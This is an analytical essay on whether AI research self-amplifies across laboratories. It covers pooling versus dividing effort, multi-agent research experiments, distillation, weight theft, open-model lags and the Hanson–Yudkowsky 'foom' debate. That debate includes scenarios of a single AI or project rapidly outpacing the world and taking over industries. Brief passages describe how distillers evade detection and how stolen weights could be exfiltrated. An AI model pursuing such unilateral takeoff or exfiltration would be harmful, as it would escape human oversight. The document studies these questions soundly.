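Two laboratories that are each below 1 can become self-amplifying as a pair only if each helps the other. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for two linked kinds of algorithm inside one laboratory, and the same algebra works for two laboratories. The pair amplifies if the product of the transfers in each direction is larger than the product of the amounts by which the laboratories fall short of 1. For two laboratories with values of 0.7, that threshold is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If B gets 0.9 from A and gives nothing back, the product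 of the transfers is zero, and the pair stays below the threshold however much B learns. If A gets just 0.2 in return, the product is 0.18, and the pair amplifies.

Copying can therefore be the first half of a feedback loop. A follower might use its copy of the leader's model for its own research and publish a training method that the leader had missed. If the leader then adopts that method, the leader's earlier improvement has indirectly sped up its own research.

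## Dividing research among organisations

In the three-laboratory example, each new laboratory brought its own staff and chips, so the example cannot show whether the number of organisations matters in itself. If the total supply of researchers (human or AI) and chips were fixed, would research progress faster in one organisation or in several?

When research is divided among separate laboratories, they make the same discoveries twice, each pays for its own training run, and none can afford a run as large as they could manage together. But a very large organisation can hinder its own work, and several smaller ones may try a wider variety of approaches. Rivals may also spend more or work faster than a single organisation would, but the comparison here holds total effort fixed for now. It covers only the pace of research, which in Burtsev's model is not enough by itself to take a network past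 the threshold for self-amplifying progress.

### Four laboratories and one exponent

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given input produces. Ord uses one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For laboratories that start from the same level of technology, it comes down to

**pace of progress = productivity × (research effort)^λ**

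The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to go twice as fast. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

Take four equal laboratories, each with one unit of effort and a productivity of 1.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Four isolated laboratories | 1^0.5 | 1 each |
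| One pooled laboratory | 4^0.5 | 2 |
| Four laboratories that share everything and never overlap | 4 × 1^0.5 | 4 together |

Whether sharing beats pooling depends on what causes the diminishing returns, and the formula uses one exponent, λ, for two different causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a λ below 1 to duplicated work in parallel research. Ord attributes it to both duplication and difficulties of coordination.

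If the whole effect is congestion, meaning that people in a large organisation wait for decisions and for each other, four small laboratories avoid it and make 4 units of progress. If the whole effect is duplication, 4 units of effort aimed at the same problems produce 2 units of distinct discoveries, whoever employs the researchers, so the sharing laboratories do no better than the pooled one. They may do worse, because a single research director can assign different problems in advance, while separate laboratories learn about an overlap only after they have done the work. If congestion and duplication contribute equally to the exponent, the four laboratories make about 2.7 units.

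The four laboratories together make 4 units of discoveries, so with complete sharing they outperform the pooled laboratory if more than half of those discoveries are distinct.

### Duplication and congestion among AI agents

Inventors have often reached the same idea at the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. AI laboratories read the same papers and use similar chips, so they probably duplicate a good deal of each other's research. They rarely publish their failed experiments, however, so outsiders cannot measure how much their work overlaps. The closest evidence comes from much smaller experiments, in which researchers set several AI agents to work on one problem and can see every attempt.

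*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that were rewriting a software library in assembly language. Both built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. The paper's own system avoids this with a coordinating agent that gives each worker a different experiment. Removing these assignments slowed average progress in every comparison, and the coordinator accounted for less than 0.6% of the text the system processed. A pooled laboratory may therefore be able to prevent much of its duplication with little extra computation.

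The same work allows a rough guess at λ. Going from one worker to 15 cut the elapsed time of a run by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. If the results were equally good, λ would be about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate λ, and they found that the best number of workers varied between tasks. At a λ of 0.7, the pooled laboratory in the example makes 2.6 units of progress, and the sharing laboratories make more only if about two thirds of their discoveries are distinct.

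If companies share what failed as well as what worked, they can avoid repeating each other's failures. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of agents that keeps a shared record of failed approaches. When the task was to improve the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached in 65. The team differed from the single agent in other ways too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the record alone.

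There is also some good evidence of congestion. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents 12 hours to work on tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Members of a team shared a forum, the teams had no contact with each other, and an automatic scorer picked the best solution. With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried both, by 8% to 30%. Enlarging the single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four.

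The likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on its discoveries, but it can make a large team settle on one approach too soon. Wang and colleagues cite studies of human groups in which dense communication also spreads good solutions quickly but ends exploration early. However, a hundred agents working in complete isolation did worse than ten teams of ten on 10 of 12 tasks.

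The experiment tested each team size above ten only one to five times. At the two largest sizes, the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. The automatic scorer also made it easy to pick the winner, whereas a laboratory choosing between research directions may not find out which is best until it has paid for a large training run.

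Even taken at face value, the result supports dividing research among separate groups more than among separate organisations, because a single company can set up ten teams and keep them apart. Its managers would have to tolerate some repeated work and leave a team alone when its early results look poor. Separate companies repeat work and leave each other alone by default, which may be their main advantage.

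The evidence on coordinators is mixed. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work. On the three tasks they tested, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and agents working alone. Zhang and colleagues found that a coordinator helped. In both systems, workers learned about each other's findings only through the coordinator, but Wang and colleagues' workers had to wait for it, while Zhang and colleagues' ran several trials on each assignment. That probably explains part of the difference in results, and it suggests that λ depends on how an organisation runs its research as well as on the research itself.

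In the four-laboratory example, the laboratories' work never overlaps, but sharing alone does not ensure this. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and also had specialised roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 1.3% to 33.9% less delay than code from agents that only shared. Rival companies can publish their results, but they have no shared research director to assign them different roles.

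Adding agents does not always improve results, no matter how they divide the work. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. The team only matched the single agent, even with two to three times the computing. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents instead of one raised the average best score on a programming contest problem by 21%, but did not improve results on a task about training a small language model better. The training task was the most similar of the experiment's four tasks to the work of an AI laboratory.

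### A ceiling on parallel research

In the production function above, a laboratory can reach any speed by adding enough researchers, even if λ is low. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test their improvements in sequence. In his model, useful research effort is limited by the scarcer of two inputs, researchers and "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods for dividing and recombining their work.

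Trammell's conclusion depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the number of automated researchers, the usual predictions of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they lag behind that number but improve faster than the technological frontier, the explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot keep raising it indefinitely. Trammell's argument is theoretical and has no measured values. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents one research problem for a fixed time to find where extra agents stop being useful. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to that design, and on their four tasks the limit for a single team was below 100 agents.

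Splitting an organisation does not remove every limit on the speed of research. Some experiments contain long sequences of computation in which each step has to wait for the one before. A three-month training run still takes three months if the organisation is split into four laboratories, and extra chips only allow more runs at the same time. Trammell thinks faster chips and other technical advances are the way to shorten such sequences.

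Dividing research among organisations can help when coordination limits how much effort each one can use. If an organisation can usefully employ only two units of effort at a time, a pooled laboratory with four units wastes half of them, while four laboratories with one unit each waste none. This advantage is temporary if the number of AI researchers keeps growing. If automation multiplies the effort at each laboratory by 16, and λ is 0.5 entirely because of congestion, each laboratory makes 4 units of progress. The four together make 16, although their total effort has risen from 4 units to 64. Each laboratory is now as congested as one large organisation. To keep avoiding congestion, the number of separate groups would have to grow with the number of researchers, which one company could arrange as easily as four.

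Automated researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably when AI takes over from human researchers. That would weaken one of the better arguments for splitting up a laboratory.

### Splitting the chips

Laboratories can share ideas without using them up, but they have to divide computing capacity because two of them cannot use the same chip at once. Suppose 100 units of capacity are available for one round of self-improvement, and laboratories use them for experiments and then a final training run.

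| Arrangement | Final training run | Left for experiments | Experiments the size of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled laboratory | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Four laboratories, same size of model | 20 each | 5 each | 0.25 each |
| Four laboratories, smaller models | 5 each | 20 each | 4 each, at a quarter of the size |

If the four laboratories each match the pooled laboratory's model, their training runs use 80 units in total instead of 20. If they instead keep as much in total for experiments as the pooled laboratory does, each one's largest training run is a quarter of the size. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and at that rate better algorithms would take about 15 months to make up the difference.

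It is unclear how much the lost experiments matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing from how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, more research labour can stand in for missing computing capacity, but if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two holds back progress.

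The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58, so labour can replace computing quite easily. In a second model, the important input is the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, calculated as research computing divided by training computing. This model gives an elasticity of about −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more large experiments.

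The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research computing was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed that every company's research computing was one third of its training computing in every year. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, since it falls to 0.89, just under 1, when the price of computing is calculated another way.

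If labour can replace computing, dividing the chips does little harm beyond the extra computing used for repeated training runs. If it cannot, the number of large experiments determines the rate of progress, and the four-laboratory example gives a different result. The pooled laboratory has 4 such experiments and, with λ at 0.5, again makes 2 units of progress. Each separate laboratory that trains a model of the same size has 0.25 of an experiment, which gives it half a unit. Even with complete sharing and no overlap, the four together make only 2 units. The repeated training runs have removed the separate laboratories' whole advantage over pooling, and any overlap puts them behind.

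This result would be weaker if laboratories could learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, because each of the four could still run 250 of them. Fragmentation therefore does the most harm to research on methods whose benefits appear only in very large models.

Pooling chips would ease a computing bottleneck but not remove it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour cannot replace computing, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. Combining four stocks raises that limit once. After that, progress can accelerate without more chips only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

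### Similar models and similar ideas

Several laboratories can do better than one average laboratory even if they never combine their discoveries, because everyone can adopt the best result. Wang and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. If the scores of different attempts are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the expected best of four is about one standard deviation above the average.

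Attempts by similar models may not be independent. The expected gain from picking the best attempt falls by half if three quarters of the variation in scores comes from something the four laboratories share, such as a blind spot in all their models, and it falls to zero if all of the variation does.

Trammell believes that present models are far from independent of one another. Even if every copy of Claude were as clever as Einstein, they would share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Models from different companies should differ more than copies of one model do, but they learn from much of the same public text, and a model trained on a leading model's outputs may pick up its ways of reasoning.

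People still supply some of the variety, because they choose the research problems at the leading companies and disagree about which ones are promising. Full automation would remove this source of variety unless developers replaced it. Trammell expects that developers could eventually make a group of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size, since retraining a model is easier than changing a person's mind. But variety may slow short-term progress. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared agents that reported to a main agent with a team whose members messaged each other. In 50 rounds, the agents under a main agent found seven improvements, mostly small adjustments to settings. The team found three, but they were more varied and more complex.

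Differences between models also have to last long enough to be useful. In one example from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), several models worked on a mathematics problem without seeing each other's answers. Claude proposed a structured pattern, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o proposed a trivial list of identical values. A model that had to combine the answers chose the trivial one and wrote a mathematical justification for it. Separate organisations offer some protection against losing ideas this way, because a laboratory that disagrees with the majority can keep testing its own.

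### The speed effect of a merger

The effect of merging existing laboratories depends heavily on what they already shared. If λ is about 0.7, as Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest, four laboratories that each make 1 unit of progress alone would make 2.6 units after merging, ignoring any saving on training runs. If the four had been isolated, each was advancing by only 1 unit, so the merger is a large gain. If they had shared everything but half of their discoveries were duplicates, they were making 2 units together, so the merger still helps. If 80% of their discoveries were distinct, they were making 3.2 units, and the merger slows them down.

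AI companies in late 2026 were keeping many of their methods secret, which puts them some way from complete sharing. A merger would also let them use their chips for one large training run. On balance it would probably speed up research at first, though the size of the effect is anyone's guess. (The case for merging on grounds of safety is a separate matter.)

Full cooperation without a merger takes extra work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that a group can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources. Some of the extra work goes into setting up and maintaining the organisation. A single laboratory can also split when staff leave to found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Trammell presumes that AI researchers would not be tempted to do this, and notes that in some economic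 models the absence of that temptation would greatly speed up technological development.

A merged laboratory could try to keep the benefits of division by running several independent teams. But the biggest saving from the merger comes from training one model instead of four. If all the teams use that model for their research, they are likely to share its blind spots, however carefully managers keep them apart.

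## How improvements pass between organisations

AI laboratories learn from one another even when they try to keep their methods secret. They may pass on an idea, a tool or a finished model. The recipient has to turn an idea into working code, whereas a tool does useful work without revealing how its maker built it. The times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

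| Channel | What passes | Time to arrive | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas | Days to read, weeks or months to reproduce | The laboratory that made the discovery |
| Staff moves | Ideas, including knowledge of what failed | Weeks or months | Employers, in part |
| Purchased access | The use of a tool | The day the product launches | The seller |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of a finished model's abilities | Weeks or months | The seller, imperfectly |
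| Open-weight release | A finished model | Hours | The developer, but only before release |
| Common suppliers | Tools, such as better chips | Months or years | The supplier or its government |
| Theft | Ideas or a finished model | Hours, once the thief is inside | The victim, through better security |

### Papers and people

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, reports an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a laboratory with human researchers makes its computing about four times as effective each year. This gain comes from many separate discoveries, including small changes to a model's architecture. If a laboratory publishes one of them, its rivals can read about it with little effort, but they still need computing power to test whether it works with their own data and at their own scale.

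Rivals can learn from a product launch alone, without a paper describing the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI hid most of the working, partly so that competitors couldn't train on it, but the launch still showed other laboratories that the approach was worth spending computing power on. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. By comparison, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to the same paper.

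Researchers who change jobs take with them much of what papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and what their old employer plans to try next. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from handing over code, but it can't easily stop them from steering a new team away from approaches that failed. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, also doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

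A company can also buy a whole team. In June 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it would pay $60 billion for the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor had already spent several months training a model together, so they had probably begun sharing knowledge before the sale.

### Buying access, and the Cursor dispute

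A laboratory that pays to use a rival's model gets the model's output but learns little about how the rival trained it. The seller can end the arrangement whenever its contract allows. The best-documented attempt to end one came in the dispute after the Cursor purchase, which shows why a seller may hesitate to try.

Cursor let programmers choose between models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI was supplying a competitor's product. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. It would supply no new models to Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms.

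Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026).

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that even after a complete cut-off, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor for many tasks by entering their own OpenAI access key or installing OpenAI's coding extension. OpenAI itself recommended the extension. It wanted to stop supplying SpaceX without losing the programmers who used SpaceX's product, which is hard to do.

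The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones, including the GPT-6 model Astra. The agreement also has stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details.

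OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic passes on a guess from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing. Whatever the reason, a seller with a serious grievance and a contractual right to leave was selling more to its rival three months later. (Nobody has shown that SpaceX's own AI researchers relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor, so the case tells us about the willingness to close this channel and very little about how much research passes through it.)

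### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a leader's model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers may contain worked reasoning, code and good judgement about which method to try, all of which would be expensive to get from human experts. The follower doesn't learn how the leader built a model that could write them.

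Most of the disputes concern OpenAI. In 2025 it accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In 2026 Musk admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI cited this breach of its terms when it moved to end Cursor's access, and added that xAI has similar terms. Apparently a company can forbid its customers to distil its models and still distil a competitor's, which suggests that the terms alone don't deter much.

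Sellers can also use technical defences, such as closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much each customer uses, or hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. These make distillation slower and more expensive but can't rule it out. A distiller who spreads questions over many accounts looks much like a group of ordinary customers, and the answers a rival wants to train on are the same ones customers pay for.

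Distillation probably doesn't pass on all abilities equally well. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than China's GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests in its headline that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the American models usually refuse to write attacks for the public, since a rival that collects their answers would then get few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into this skill, and the test results are consistent with either explanation.

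### Released and stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for another purpose and remove its safeguards. The weights don't include the training data or the records of failed experiments, so the original developer keeps some advantage in building the next model.

Some companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the weights of their leading models. A developer that sells access to a closed model can still watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases weights. Only a decision made before release can stop improvements from spreading this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier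 on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, as of late 2026, the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but didn't yet seem to cover open ones.

A thief can also steal model weights from a company that keeps them private. If a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights fill about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in a little over two hours. The difficult part is getting in and copying the file unnoticed. A laboratory can make this harder by limiting how much data may leave its network in a day, though the limit also restricts its own staff. Such a limit does less to prevent the theft of methods, because a short document can describe a valuable idea.

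### Suppliers in common

When a chip designer releases a faster chip, all its customers can do more research. This counts as transfer between laboratories only if one laboratory's work contributed to the chip. For example, a laboratory's model might help the designer, who then sells the chip to that laboratory's competitors. But the designer could favour one customer, or its government could forbid sales to another country.

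AI companies sometimes buy computing power from a rival. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to TechCrunch, as cited by Clubic. At that rate Anthropic would spend $15 billion a year with a company that trains competing models. SpaceX can use the money to buy more chips and speed up its own research, even if it learns none of Anthropic's methods.

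### What the measured lags show

Researchers have mostly measured the combined effect of these channels by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The lag is the number of months by which the best open model trails the best closed one, and the gap is the difference in their capabilities.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the available open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and counted back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

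A four-month lag looks short for a gap of 8 points. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5, and those two models are about 8 points apart. Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

The lag also changes from day to day. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release under the stricter rule. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so without one it would have been more than six months by the end of May. Lag measured on a release day therefore tends to be lower than the average over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*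 (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lag at release, using a different index, and finds that GLM-5.2 came out 3.4 months after the closed model it matched.

AISI published figures in July 2026 for cyber skills alone. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for the closed model with the most similar results. On these tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber work even when new. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's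 model lags on the longer test, although AISI regards that test as the weaker evidence.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October 2026.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General, open model given the benefit of the doubt | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period | General, open model must score higher | 6 months |
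| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 on its release | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattack, GLM-5.2 only | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI's figures show the lag in cyber capabilities narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. The October cyber figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has widened again.

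The true lag is probably longer than these figures. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. If a leader uses a model for its own research for three months before selling it, and a follower matches it four months after that, the follower is seven months behind in the research.

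None of these figures measures transfer. In the copying example given earlier, the follower gains 6 points a year by itself and 4 by copying, and settles 8 points behind the leader, which is a lag of 9.6 months. A second follower that copied nothing and gained 10 points a year by itself, but started 9.6 months late, would have the same lag and the same gap every year. If the leader closed every channel, only the first follower would slow down, by 40%.

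Laboratories are quite likely to discover the same improvements independently, because their research probably overlaps a great deal. When new chips make a method practical, several laboratories may try it in the same year, and the last to finish looks as if it copied the others. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 four months after o1-preview came out. It could have copied the method, already been working on it independently, or known only that the idea worked.

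To measure transfer, researchers would have to see what happens to a follower when a channel closes. The Cursor cut-off might have been a small test if it had gone ahead. Uneven abilities in a follower's model, such as Kimi K3's, are weaker evidence. If a model does well where a rival's outputs are easy to collect and badly elsewhere, its developer is more likely to have copied the rival than if the model trailed by the same amount in everything.

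### How automation changes the channels

Automation makes it easier for a laboratory to keep its methods secret. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI agents will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, and that this will happen almost entirely out of public view. Agents don't resign to join a competitor or talk about their work at conferences. The remaining human staff may know the research plan but not the thousands of small changes that made it work. Still, each of them would be responsible for more of the programme, so a single departure could reveal more of the plan than it does now.

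Human researchers keep much of what they learn in their heads, whereas AI agents record it in code, experiment logs and written notes. A thief can copy these files far more quickly than a competitor can hire a research team. An automated laboratory therefore has fewer leaks through its staff, but it would lose much more if someone broke into its computers.

Selling access also becomes riskier for the leader. If it uses one model to help build a second, uses the second to help build a third, and then sells access to the third, a rival can use that model to work on a fourth without having paid for the first two. The leader could avoid this by keeping its best research models to itself, as Anthropic did with some models in 2026, and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It could also sell access to the strong model but limit how much each customer uses, since research on this scale takes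 an enormous number of model calls. Either choice gives up revenue, which the Cursor dispute suggests companies find hard to do. A model that a laboratory never sells is also safe from distillation unless an outsider gains access to it.

Some discoveries may be of no use to other organisations. If an agent finds a way to make one company's code run faster on that company's chips, a rival with different code gains little from learning it, whereas a better general training method would help everyone. Agents that spend their time optimising one codebase will probably find many more narrow improvements than general ones, so less would pass between organisations even without secrecy. However, AI systems have so far done research much as people do, by writing code and running experiments, and there is no strong reason to expect their more important ideas to be harder to transfer than human ones.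 Nobody has measured the proportions of narrow and general improvements.

Organisations behind the leader can also automate their research. Their agents could reproduce a new paper within days of publication and try many of the ideas that human researchers would not have had time for. Published results may then spread faster, though laboratories would have more reason to publish less.

The largest change is in what an organisation gains from released or stolen weights. A copied model used to lose its value within months, because the recipient could not improve it much and the original developer soon had something better. A model that can do AI research can help the recipient develop a successor, so copying it can start the two-way feedback that makes a network self-amplifying. But the recipient still needs chips. With a tenth of the leader's computing capacity, it can run only about a tenth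 as many copies, even before it sets any capacity aside for experiments and training.

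## Whether the leader pulls away

Leaks and copying narrow the gap between laboratories, but recursive self-improvement may widen it. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a long exchange of blog posts about which effect would be stronger. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

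### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "foom". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, although he added that a two-year jump would still support his argument. He used "local" to mean that one system would become far more intelligent than anything else in the world, including other AIs.

Yudkowsky borrowed the idea of a threshold from nuclear physics to argue for a fast takeoff. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to 0.9994 more, and grows if each leads to 1.0006. He thought that an AI already improving itself slowly might cross a similar threshold just by gaining far more computing power. He also saw no sign that minds become much harder to improve as they approach human level, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. And he believed that intelligence depends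 mostly on a mind's basic design, or architecture, which a few deep insights could supply.

His argument for locality was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concepts about it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if they run the same code. If their designs also differ, each will find it easier to learn from raw data than to import the other's knowledge. An AI can also change its own source code much more easily than it can sell that change to an AI built another way, so the gains, and the further gains that build on them, stay where they began.

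Hanson mostly accepted the speed, guessing that machine intelligence might let the economy double every week to every month. He objected to the idea that one small project could do this alone, and illustrated his doubt with an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool builds tools that help it build better tools, keeps the important ones to itself, and emerges only when it can take over most industries.

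The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. He understood what such tools would look like long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

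Hanson expected AI to develop like other new technologies, which start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on common standards that make improvements easier to share. If AI gets better mainly by accumulating knowledge and small features, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a single project would need many powerful insights in quick succession. Even 20 in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

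Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on several conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson argued that the margin is larger when, for example, quality depends on a few crucial choices or earlier wins help a firm win again. He thought it is smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from each other, because the winner's gains then also go to its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added others, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He focused mostly on these two and on how early gains in self-improvement build on each other.

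### Which premises have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about 15 years after the debate, scores the predictions that had by then been tested in some way. It puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts which Hanson admired, would not lead to powerful AI. He also looks right that AI would arrive before simulated human brains. But the essay sides with Hanson on the premises that matter for locality.

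AI designs did converge. Most leading systems now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to transformers can help with language, speech and images. Computing power also matters far more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human's. A project that needs thousands of expensive chips can't easily grow unnoticed in a basement, and it usually has to sell something to pay for them.

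Some commenters on the essay disagreed. One argued that two language models still can't exchange knowledge directly. They can train on each other's outputs, the commenter said, but developers mostly build each new model from scratch and reuse very little of the old one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. Another thought Yudkowsky was closer to right about short timelines and general-purpose designs, and Hanson about computing power, heavy investment and companies that sell their output to the world. A third saw some support for Yudkowsky in small models that match the much larger models of the previous generation.

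Hanson's conclusion that improvements spread has held up better than the most literal version of his reasons. One laboratory can benefit from another's discovery even if their models don't share concepts, because its engineers can read a paper or its model can learn from the rival model's answers. But Hanson also assumed that developers would mostly share standards and content, whereas the leading companies of 2026 keep many of their methods secret, which could keep improvements local.

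In 2008 Yudkowsky also said it would count somewhat against his view if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability on huge amounts of hardware, with the AI contributing little to its own design. He thought this unlikely, but it is roughly what happened. He expected the jump to begin before there were many AIs that could do AI theory. By late 2026 several companies were using AI in their own research and none had left the others behind, although these systems still worked under human direction and may fall short of what he had in mind. His central prediction, about what happens when AIs no longer need that direction, is still untested.

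### Lag and gap

Suppose that two laboratories, A and B, have no contact at all, and that each one's capability grows according to the same law:

**growth in capability per year = capability²**

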